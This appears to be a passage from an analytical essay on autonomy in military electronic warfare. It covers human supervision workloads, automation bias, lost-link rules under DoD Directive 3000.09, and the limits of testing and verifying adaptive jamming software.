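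Directive 3000.09 treats a homing missile fired from a fighter as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it in a way that makes it likely that only the selected target will be in view when the missile starts searching. This condition is harder to meet with a loitering weapon, which searches a larger area for longer. Suppose a missile searches a circle with a radius of 5 kilometres for one minute, while a loitering weapon searches one with a radius of 20 kilometres for two hours. The loitering weapon covers 16 times the area for 120 times as long, so if other radars switch on at random, it is exposed to 1,920 times as many of them. A Harpy that will attack any radar of a listed type is therefore an autonomous weapon under the directive, unless staff have selected a particular battery.

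The word "materiel" is also less reassuring here, because a radar is equipment that people often work inside or beside. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, made the same point about tanks to Breaking Defense, saying "There's a lot of vagueness there." The vagueness is harmless for a jammer, because the crew only loses its radar picture, but a warhead that targets the radar will probably kill them.

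An exemption added in 2023 spares operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets. Kallenborn thought that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. On that reading, an uncrewed aircraft could fire a radar-homing missile at a battery that was tracking it, and fairly clear wording would exempt the missile from review. Oddly, an aircraft that only jammed the same battery on behalf of others would have to rely on the doubtful cross-reference to the non-lethal weapons directive.

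### How sure the software has to be

An aircraft that carries both a jammer and radar-homing missiles would use one classifier for both. The difference between jamming and firing then shows up in how confident the software should be before it acts. Let B be the benefit of acting against a real enemy radar, H the harm of acting against a harmless one, and p the probability that the radar is hostile. Acting is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means

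p > H / (B + H)

If the benefit of acting correctly is 10 and wrongly jamming a ship for 20 seconds does harm of 1, the software needs to be only 9 percent sure before jamming. If wrongly firing at the ship does harm of 1,000, it needs to be 99 percent sure before firing. A classifier that reports 95 percent confidence, and is right 95 percent of the time when it does, is therefore well above the threshold for jamming but below the one for firing. These values are invented and people would disagree about them, but no plausible values would make the two thresholds equal.

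This supports treating brief, narrow jamming of a military radar differently from firing a weapon. However, the formula covers only mistaken identity. Jamming satellite navigation under a busy air route disrupts airliners' navigation even when the software has identified its target correctly, so a commander has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

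## Can a person supervise at this speed and through jamming?

A person can supervise some electronic warfare decisions during a mission, but not all of them. An operator can easily review a detour that takes ten minutes to fly, but nobody can review every transmission from twelve jammers, so the commander has to decide more beforehand. Those who want software to act without approval say human review is impossible because signals change too quickly and jamming cuts the link to the operator. Officials who defend supervised autonomy say a person who watches and can step in remains in control. Neither claim holds for electronic warfare as a whole.

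### Eight minutes of work every minute

Suppose twelve uncrewed aircraft each send an operator four requests a minute, such as permission to jam a radar or change course, and each request takes ten seconds to judge. That makes 48 requests a minute, and

12 × 4 × 10 seconds = 480 seconds

or eight minutes of work every minute. One operator gets through six requests in the first minute and leaves 42 waiting. The last of those will wait about seven minutes, and a missile fired from 40 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds.

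Adding operators has limited benefit. Eight could keep up only if requests arrived at even intervals and nobody paused. Ten could handle requests that arrive at random, usually after a wait of about a second, but using ten operators for twelve aircraft would save few people compared with putting pilots in them. Two operators might also approve conflicting actions, such as jamming a frequency that another aircraft needs for its radar.

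The load falls sharply if a person approves types of action instead. Suppose the commander approves the standard responses to known radars before take-off, so that only one request in twelve needs a decision in flight. The operator then gets four requests a minute, which take 40 seconds to judge. If requests arrive at random, each waits ten seconds on average and takes another ten to judge. An answer after 20 seconds is fine for a detour, but it takes half of the missile's flight time. The operator can therefore be too slow to protect an aircraft under attack, even with a third of the time idle.

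Approving a whole plan takes even less work. If a plan covers all twelve aircraft for ten minutes and takes three minutes to read, the commander spends 18 seconds on it per minute of flight. However, the same plan covers 480 actions, which leaves less than 0.4 seconds for each. The commander is therefore judging the plan's rules and boundaries, and has to trust the software to apply them.

| What the person approves | Decisions in flight | Work per minute of flight |
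|---|---|---|
| Every action | 48 a minute | 8 minutes |
| Exceptions to approved types, at one request in twelve | 4 a minute | 40 seconds |
| Exceptions to approved types, at half of all requests | 24 a minute | 4 minutes |
| A plan that lasts ten minutes | 1 every ten minutes | 18 seconds |
| A plan that surprises make obsolete every two minutes | 1 every two minutes | 90 seconds |

One operator can judge at most six requests a minute, or one in eight of the requests. If more than that fall outside the approved types, the queue keeps growing. Approval by type or by plan therefore works well when an opponent behaves as expected, but fails when the opponent has just switched to wartime radar modes.

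A human on the loop doesn't create a queue, because the software acts without waiting. But at ten seconds per check, the operator can check only six actions a minute, or one in eight. If the software gets one action in a hundred wrong, it makes a mistake about every two minutes, and an operator who checks at random finds one about every 17 minutes. Listing the least certain decisions first would help the operator catch mistakes the software was unsure about, but decisions where a classifier is confident and wrong would be at the bottom of the list.

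### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets, in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each sprint, which lasts about two weeks, software developers watch crews work, write a tool for one part of the job and improve it using the crews' comments.

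The first DASH sprint took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense reported that, at what appears to be the same event, the tools doubled the number of problems people could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions. The officer in charge said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

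The second experiment, in July 2025, tested choosing a weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes seven teams, six from companies and one from the military. The final runs compared crews working alone with crews using the tools. The third experiment, that September, required complete courses of action. Its problems included electromagnetic battle management, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), written for the Air Force. Crews came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

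| | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Plan a course of action |
| People alone | About 10 minutes, by one participant's account | About 19 minutes |
| Software | Under 10 seconds | Under a minute |
| Errors | Software about as accurate as people | 48 percent of people's plans viable, against 97 percent for the best tool |
| Quantity | 30 times as many options | More options than people produced |

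The published speeds are not quite consistent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the July tools were sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). A sixteenth of ten minutes is about 38 seconds, not under ten seconds. In September he reported a time saving of up to 90 percent, which would cut 19 minutes to about two. The figures may cover different parts of the job, but the Air Force doesn't explain the difference.

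The conditions of the September comparison also favoured the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken crews outside their normal training and put them under time pressure (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Crews and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. The crews forgot parts of it, but the company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and rewritten the text for its software beforehand. One participant had two years' training but no experience of electronic warfare. Human operators added the weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

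Even so, the results give good reason to think that software can produce more options than crews can, and much sooner. It is less clear that people can check those options. In July, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to read one tool's output. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but the ranking then determined which ones the crew saw. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid. Ohlund said that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, but the crews were working without that correction.

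The Air Force's accounts of the July and September sprints don't say how many bad recommendations the crews caught, which is the figure that matters most for supervision. The 97 percent describes the best tool's plans, not what a crew did with them. A crew that produced only 48 percent viable plans under the same conditions might well have approved some of the tool's bad plans or rejected good ones.

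The Air Force collected the data on workload and teamwork itself in July, through its research laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing. The Department of War said the data confirmed that AI can speed up decisions with humans "at the center of the process", but it published no workload scores. DefenseScoop watched part of the sprint and reported that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

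In 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three sprints in a larger experiment called MASH. Space Force members took part for the first time and four allied nations observed, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. Host (2026) reported in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the service again saw faster decisions. A later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. Elizabeth Frost, who led that sprint for the research laboratory, said that well-designed tools can free an operator's attention, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

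A quick recommendation may still have to wait for someone else's approval. Ohlund said that air battle managers lack the authority to carry out space or cyber operations (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). If a plan requires jamming a satellite link, the battle manager may accept it in seconds and then spend minutes finding the officer who can order it. Deciding before the mission who may approve each type of operation would shorten that wait, but better software doesn't.

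### When people trust the aid too much

An operator who has enough time can still approve a mistake. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s as automation bias and complacency.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer, manage fuel and watch an automated engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. The volunteers noticed about four-fifths of its failures when its reliability varied, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant, because they had come to rely on it and checked it less.

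Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simulated flight task in 1999 in which the gauges were always right but a computer aid sometimes was not. When the aid failed to mention an event, people using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds followed it. The participants were students rather than trained crews, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to battle managers. But the students could check the aid against reliable gauges and faced no incoming missile, advantages a battle manager may not have.

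Training may help, but a little knowledge may not be enough. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the advice slightly. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification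 request, probably because of a fault.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, six times the ten seconds in the workload example. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, not false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Extra information would have helped them more than a faster display. The inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had held fire a little longer.

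A day or so later, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on, fired a radar-homing missile at what turned out to be a Patriot radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the software mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

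A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It recommended more operator oversight. It also noted that the coalition had flown 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very low error rate to kill people.

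The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine partly acknowledges this history. According to NDTV, an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting says that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Giving crews the time and information to do that thinking is harder than stating the principle.

### What jamming does to the link

All of this assumes that the operator can communicate with the aircraft, which jamming is meant to prevent. The jammer is usually closer to the aircraft than the operator is. If the operator's transmitter is 200 kilometres from the aircraft and an enemy jammer is 40 kilometres from it, the jamming arrives 25 times as strong as the operator's signal, given equal power and antennas. A directional antenna, or a satellite or another aircraft relaying the signal, can make up for some of this difference.

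A second link can help too. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, tested one on a small wheeled robot that drove around a square with one-metre sides. The robot kept two Wi-Fi connections open on different bands. A classifier monitored the spectrum and switched the traffic to the other band after detecting jamming three times in a row. Control came back after 141 milliseconds on average, during which an aircraft at 200 metres per second would fly 28 metres. The robot strayed 79 percent less from its path than when it had to log in to the second network from scratch.

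The jammer in this test was a few metres away and sent a single steady tone for five seconds. Barajas and colleagues acknowledge that a jammer could defeat the method by following the robot from band to band, which an enemy air defence unit would presumably try to do.

A link can also fail partially. For a given transmitter power, a message sent at 100 bits a second carries 10,000 times as much energy per bit as video sent at a million bits a second. An order to stop may therefore get through long after the video has broken up, but the operator would no longer know whether to send it. Designers should reserve the link's last usable capacity for a few facts, such as what the aircraft is jamming and the classifier's confidence.

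### Return, hold or continue

Someone has to decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if it loses contact. The usual choices suit different missions.

| On losing the link | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base or to the last place with a signal | Surveillance and other missions that can wait | The enemy can send aircraft home just by jamming them, and the fighters lose their cover |
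| Hold in a safe area | Short interruptions outside missile range | The aircraft burns fuel and flies a predictable pattern |
| Continue under prior permission | Protecting a crew, or finishing an action that an operator has already chosen | Nobody can correct a mistake or pass on a new order, such as a ceasefire |

These choices can follow one another. An uncrewed aircraft might keep jamming until the fighters are out of range, hold for five minutes and then go home.

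A commander could also make permission expire unless the operator renews it, say every 30 seconds. That limits unsupervised jamming to half a minute, but it also lets an enemy switch off the jammer by jamming the link for that long. If the jammer is keeping a missile away from a fighter, stopping could be fatal, so a commander may reasonably let permission to jam last until the fighters have passed. Permission to fire should usually still expire if the link is lost, even on the same aircraft, because a weapon might kill the wrong people.

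### The directive's rule on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. After losing the link, such a weapon could finish its attack on a missile battery the operator had chosen, but it could not switch to a second battery that turned on its radar a minute later.

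The Department of Defense's 2023 version omits that sentence. The effect is similar, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon applies whether or not the link works. A weapon that waits for its operator while the link is up but picks its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode. The 2023 text requires the senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, unless an exemption applies. A rarely used fallback can therefore determine how the department classifies the whole weapon.

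A weapon that can't finish an engagement within the commander's limits must stop or get input from its operator, and if the link is down, it can only stop. But losing the link doesn't by itself require the weapon to stop if the engagement stays within those limits.

The definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon may be more demanding. It requires that operators be able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon system fails, and jamming counts as a cause of failure. On a strict reading, a weapon whose supervisor depends on one radio link that an enemy can jam doesn't meet the definition, so it doesn't qualify for the exemptions for supervised defensive weapons. A weapon whose crew sits beside it or is connected to it by cable easily meets the definition. The directive doesn't state this consequence, and officials might read it more loosely.

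### What Ukraine's drones do on board

Thousands of aircraft have lost their links to operators in the war in Ukraine. Barajas and colleagues repeat an estimate that about 10,000 drones were lost each month, mostly to jamming and false navigation signals. The estimate goes back at least to a May 2023 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, so it reflects an early stage of the drone war and is a poor guide to losses in 2026.

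Developers responded by moving functions onto the drone, starting with the last part of the flight. A small drone often loses its link as it descends, because hills and buildings block the signal and jammers protect the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and the drone's own computer steers toward it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that such autonomy raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The estimate is rough and doesn't come from a controlled test, but the gain is large enough to explain why both armies wanted terminal guidance.

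Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal during the attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 and continued along planned routes with the help of AI, and that their warheads went off automatically when they reached the chosen targets. Nobody outside the service has confirmed how many drones did this. By its account, people had picked the targets in advance, so the drones were acting on permission already given. The targets were parked aircraft, which are much easier to specify in advance than a mobile radar that may not be transmitting yet.

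Since 2024, both armies have also flown growing numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot sees a clear picture until impact. Cables limit range, can snag or break, and are useless for a fast jet. Still, their use shows that an army under heavy jamming may prefer to keep a person in control when it can.

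This evidence strongly supports on-board navigation and steering. It is little help in judging software that chooses its own targets or jamming techniques, because in these cases people had already picked the drones' targets.

### What a person can judge in time

Whether a person can approve an action depends less on the kind of technology than on how many seconds remain and how harmful it would be to wait.

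| Step | Time available | What a person can realistically do |
|---|---|---|
| Jam a radar that is tracking a crewed aircraft | Seconds | Authorise it before take-off |
| Jam a known radar on behalf of other aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Approve the plan or type of action, and exceptions if there are few |
| Decide how to treat an unfamiliar signal | Minutes outside missile range, seconds inside it | Judge it outside missile range; set a cautious default for inside |
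| Reroute an uncrewed aircraft | Minutes if it can circle | Approve the route |
| Fire at a radar that threatens nobody at the moment | Minutes or longer | Approve each launch after checking other evidence |
| Act after losing the link | None | Set the rule before take-off |
| Stop jamming that has begun | As long as it continues | Intervene, if the link works and the display shows the problem |

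The claim that approval is impossible therefore holds for the first row but not for several of the others. The third row is the hardest to classify, because the same signal may leave plenty of time for one aircraft and almost none for another. A battle manager could use that difference by having the distant aircraft report first.

Supervisors also need a display built for intervention. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, modelled a person watching four delivery drones with eight readings each. The simulated person knew each reading only as it stood at the last glance, so their knowledge of the readings they weren't looking at went out of date. With twelve aircraft there would be 96 readings, and checking each for half a second would take 48 seconds, which is longer than the missile takes to arrive.

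Highlighting every possible problem doesn't solve this, because too many alarms overwhelm people and frequent false ones lead them to ignore the rest. Klößner and colleagues trained a program to highlight a reading only when the person probably didn't know it and that mattered enough to justify interrupting them. A rotor failure counted a hundred times as much as the distance to the destination. In one case the program stopped highlighting a danger once the simulated person had seen it, even though the danger continued. In others it failed to highlight something important. These are early results without real users, but the principle of showing operators what they don't yet know suits battle management well.

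For a jammer, that would include any departure from the approved plan, how many seconds remain, and what the software will do if nobody answers. Directive 3000.09 already requires interfaces to give transparent feedback on a system's status, for example by clearly indicating which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. A display that met this standard would have shown the Patriot officer in April 2003 that "ready" meant the system would fire.

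The operator also needs evidence that didn't come from the classifier. NDTV reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. These checks take a computer very little time, and a flagged anomaly gives the operator a specific reason to reject the target.

Crews would also have to practise rejecting wrong labels. Exercises could include them at irregular intervals, since the volunteers in the 1993 experiment stayed alert when the automation's reliability varied. Recording how many wrong labels a crew catches, and how many correct ones it rejects, would also supply figures missing from the DASH accounts.

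## Can an adaptive system be verified before it is used?

Engineers can verify some parts of an adaptive electronic warfare system before take-off, such as the check that keeps it off taboo frequencies. They cannot verify that the whole system will respond well to an opponent who is trying to make it fail. Flight tests, simulations, mathematical proofs and safety monitors all reduce the uncertainty, but usually by less than a successful demonstration suggests.

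### A million combinations

Suppose six emitters are active in an area and each has ten modes. The software could then meet a million combinations of modes. Simulating them all at one minute per run would take almost two years, and testing them in the air at ten runs a day would take about 274 years. If each emitter could also be in any of 100 places, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations, even ignoring the order in which the emitters switch on.

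Most of these combinations hardly differ, so testers don't try to cover them all. Many software faults appear whenever two particular conditions occur together, and covering every pair of conditions takes far fewer runs. Six emitters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of modes, for a total of 1,500. Each run covers 15 of these, and a well-chosen set of 121 runs covers them all. But those runs may miss a fault that appears only when three radars are in particular modes, and engineers can't rule out such a fault by reading a neural network's weights.

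### What thirty flights without a failure prove

Testers therefore fly a sample and draw a statistical conclusion from it. Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a perfect record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

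Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Thirty flights without a failure leave an upper bound of about 10 percent on the failure rate. To show that the system fails less than once in a thousand flights, testers would need about 3,000 flights without a failure, which would take six years at two flights per working day. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half.

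| Independent flights | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

If the testers had chosen the 14 conditions that Guardrails passed on the X-62A at random, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 19 percent. They deliberately picked hard conditions, so that figure is too pessimistic. The true failure rate can also be far below the bound, and engineers usually have evidence besides the number of flights. They don't need 3,000 flights to test a new wing, because they can calculate the stress on it at speeds nobody has flown. They have no comparable theory for a neural network that sorts radar signals, so the number of tests matters more.

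### An opponent who looks for the weak spot

The 3/n rule assumes that the chance of failure is the same on every flight, that the results are independent, and that the test flights are a fair sample of wartime ones. The results are often not independent. Testers may learn little more from ten runs past the same emitter on one afternoon than from two or three. Twelve aircraft that carry the same classifier don't count as twelve independent trials either, because they will tend to make the same mistake.

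An adapting opponent also breaks the other two assumptions. Suppose the software mishandles one radar mode in 1,000. Testers who choose modes at random will see it fail in about one encounter in 1,000, but that rate no longer applies once an enemy crew finds the bad mode and keeps using it. The software then fails almost every time. If 50 missile batteries each try a new mode at random in every encounter and share their results, they will find the bad one after about 20 encounters each.

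Something very similar happened in the board game Go. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, had practised on millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. It was not a good player, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders. A later team tried three ways of repairing the weakness, and newly trained attackers defeated all three.

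The attacking program had one big advantage because it could play against a copy of KataGo any number of times. An air defence crew normally has no copy of the aircraft's software, but it could get one by recovering a computer from a crashed drone. Small uncrewed aircraft are meant to be cheap enough that losing some is acceptable.

### Simulated radars and secret ones

Thousands of simulated missions seem to get around the shortage of flights, but the resulting bound applies only to the simulated world. Suppose the simulation is accurate for 95 percent of the situations an aircraft will meet and tells engineers nothing about the other 5 percent. If the simulated failure rate is at most 0.1 percent, the real one could still be as high as

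0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 5.1%

Three million more runs would hardly change this, because nearly all of it comes from what the simulation leaves out. Recording real signals and correcting the model would reduce it.

Real signals differ from simulated ones in many small ways. For example, a transmitter drifts as it warms up, and two receivers from the same production line respond slightly differently. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, in *Over-the-Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018), worked with 24 types of radio signal. They treated the step from simulated to real transmissions as a separate learning problem and retrained the last layers of their network on recordings. Retraining works well when engineers can record the signal, but they have no recordings of a radar mode that the enemy is saving for wartime.

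A *digital twin*, a computer model updated with data from the real system as that system changes, could narrow the gap. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that few weapon programmes reported having a digital twin that fully meets leading industry practice, and few were testing a complete digital prototype in a digital version of its operating environment. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on testing policy, including the use of digital twins, repeated rounds of testing and earlier involvement of testers. The Defense Department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejection came from the Navy and concerned agreements on user feedback, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*. By 12 August 2026 the department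 had addressed none of the 13, according to a letter from lawmakers who oppose its cuts to testing, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

Better modelling can't close the gap left by secret enemy radars. The nearest substitute for testing on them is to hide some known radars from the software during training and test it on those. Suppose engineers train a classifier on 30 types of radar, test it on ten others, and find that it correctly reports nine of the ten as unknown. For one failure in ten, the table above gives an upper bound of 39 percent on the failure rate, so even this good result leaves a lot of uncertainty. The ten also resemble the other 30 more than a new design would, since all 40 have similar purposes and components.

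### Deceiving the classifier on purpose

An opponent may also change a signal to mislead the classifier. Deliberate changes mislead it far more effectively than random noise of the same size, and a simplified classifier shows why.

Suppose the classifier takes 100 measurements of a signal and gives the missile battery's radar a score of 2 and a harmless ship's radar a score of 1. Each measurement counts slightly toward one radar or the other, so that a change of 1 in any measurement moves the difference between the scores by 0.1. Random noise of about 0.15 on every measurement mostly cancels out. It typically moves the difference by

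0.1 × 0.15 × √100 = 0.15

which leaves the battery's radar ahead. If the enemy instead shifts every measurement by 0.15 in the direction that favours the ship, the shifts add up:

0.1 × 0.15 × 100 = 1.5

The ship's radar now leads by 0.5, so the classifier gives the wrong answer, although no measurement has changed by more than ordinary noise. With 10,000 measurements instead of 100, a deliberate change would be 100 times as effective as noise.

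*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2019), by Sadeghi and Larsson, showed that very small additions to a radio signal considerably reduced the accuracy of neural networks that classify such signals. The additions reduced accuracy much more than conventional jamming of the same power. One version of the attack worked without access to the target network or advance knowledge of the signal.

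Their networks classified types of communication signal in simulation, so the experiment doesn't establish that a missile crew could do the same to a fighter's receiver. The crew's altered pulse would have to survive reflections on the way to the aircraft and still work as a radar pulse. Engineers can also train a classifier on altered signals, which usually helps against the alterations they included. But a crew may have simpler options, such as copying the pulse pattern of a common navigation radar for a few seconds, or placing a cheap transmitter several kilometres away to imitate the battery's radar.

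### Aircraft that work alone and fail together

Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and every pair can interact. Suppose each aircraft stops jamming a radar when another aircraft is already jamming it, and resumes when the other stops. Each aircraft passes when tested alone. But if two aircraft check at the same moment, each detects the other and both stop. At the next check, neither detects any jamming, so both resume. The radar then has a clear view half the time, even though both programs meet their specifications.

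Financial markets have had this problem on a large scale. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within minutes. The two federal regulators that investigated it found that in one 14-second period, high-speed trading firms bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their programs were largely passing the same contracts back and forth.

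Simulation is well suited to finding such loops when one company has written all the software, because the company can run twelve copies together thousands of times. Staggering the checks by a random delay would prevent the loop in the example above. Finding loops is much harder when the formation includes aircraft from another company or an ally, since the developer may not have their code. The enemy's radars add to the difficulty because they also react to the formation.

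### Limits on jamming at test ranges

A flight against real emitters with real jamming would answer many of these questions, but armed forces cannot jam freely in peacetime. In the United States and Canada, units must clear electronic attack in tests and exercises with aviation authorities and other users of the spectrum. Jamming can affect a large area. The Federal Aviation Administration warned that a test planned at China Lake, California, in June 2016 could make GPS unreliable for high-altitude aircraft up to 476 nautical miles (about 880 kilometres) away. Radar jamming is easier to contain because the jammer can use a narrow beam, but it can still affect radars used by ships, weather services and air traffic control.

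Advance clearance is especially awkward for an adaptive jammer because the request must list frequencies, power and times, while the test is meant to show which frequencies the software will choose. The range can approve a set of frequencies and let the software choose among them, but testers then learn only how it behaves within that set.

Secrecy limits tests as well. Foreign satellites and ships can record what a jammer transmits over an open range, so developers prefer to test their best techniques indoors. The Benefield Anechoic Facility at Edwards Air Force Base in California can hold a bomber, but it is only about 80 metres long. Engineers there can imitate a radar 40 kilometres away by weakening and delaying its signal, but they can't have several aircraft manoeuvre around it. A test programme for an adaptive jammer therefore has to combine results from chambers, simulations and restricted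 flights, without testing the complete system under wartime conditions.

### Proof for small components

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a program, avoids the problem of sampling. Engineers write a requirement, such as "the output frequency is never on the taboo list", as a formula. They also translate the program into mathematics, and software called a solver searches for an input that would violate the requirement. If the solver proves that there is none, the result covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. If it finds one, the engineers have an example to work on.

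This is practical for a short program that compares a frequency with a list, but much harder for a neural network. In a common design, each artificial neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. If the solver knows which neurons pass on their inputs, the network reduces to linear equations, which it can solve easily. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros, so the solver has to rule out huge groups of them at a time.

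In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues applied formal verification to 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each, designed to help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. They proved several safety properties and found an input that violated another, which testing might never have found. Each network took only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, whereas a classifier that works on the raw radio signal may take thousands.

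Even a correct proof depends on its assumptions. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that fooled image classifiers a verifier had declared safe. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, but real computers round their numbers. That problem is fixable, but a deeper one is that nobody can write a formula for "this radar is hostile". Engineers can therefore prove that measurement errors of up to 1 percent won't change the label of a given recorded signal, but not that the label was right.

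### A monitor needs something safe to do

With run-time assurance, which Guardrails provided on the X-62A, engineers have to verify only the backup controller and the monitor that overrides the complex software. The complex software doesn't have to be correct, and the other two parts may be small enough for a formal proof.

The approach has a good record in service. Since 2014, F-16s have carried an automatic system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and Lockheed Martin credits it with saving more than ten pilots. It works partly because the danger is easy to measure and the remedy, rolling upright and climbing, is almost always safe.

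A jammer rarely has such a remedy. The natural backup is to stop transmitting, which is right if the software is about to transmit on a distress frequency but wrong if a fighter depends on the jamming. A designer could instead use a standard jamming technique from the threat library as the backup. The monitor would then have to determine whether that technique would work better than the new one, which is the problem the adaptive software was supposed to solve.

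The monitor can also share a fault with the software it checks. If the software would steer the aircraft out of its permitted area on one flight in 100, and the monitor fails to stop it one time in 1,000, the aircraft should leave the area on only one flight in 100,000, provided the two failures are independent. But if both programs get the aircraft's position from the same satellite receiver, one false signal can give both the wrong position, and the monitor will keep the aircraft inside the wrong area. A second source of position, such as an inertial sensor that measures the aircraft's own movements, would remove most of that risk.

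### Updates after approval

Test results apply to the software version that flew. If engineers retrain the classifier on a new radar, how it classifies old radars may change too, so the 3,000 successful flights are strictly evidence only for the previous version. If the software keeps learning in the air, the same problem arises after every encounter. Directive 3000.09 requires repeat testing and review after some changes, but forces may need to counter an enemy's new radar mode within hours.

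The usual compromise is to freeze the model during each mission and release updates in stages:

1. Engineers record the exact version and its training data, then repeat all the earlier simulations along with new ones for the radar that prompted the change.
2. The new version flies in "shadow mode", in which it proposes responses while the approved version controls the jammer.
3. A few aircraft use the new version fully, and the rest follow if it works.
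4. Every aircraft keeps the previous version, so that the crew can go back to it.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The update contained new data for recognising threats, much like an update to a threat library, and a bug in the company's own checking software had let it through. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing updates in stages.

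Staging catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If an update fails in one encounter in 100, and the first ten aircraft have ten encounters each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63 percent. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 encounters, the chance is under 10 percent. Each stage also leaves the rest of the fleet with the old library for longer. A frozen model gives up some of the adaptability that makes cognitive electronic warfare attractive. For now, a reasonable compromise seems to be to let the software choose freely among techniques engineers have already tested, but not invent new ones in flight.

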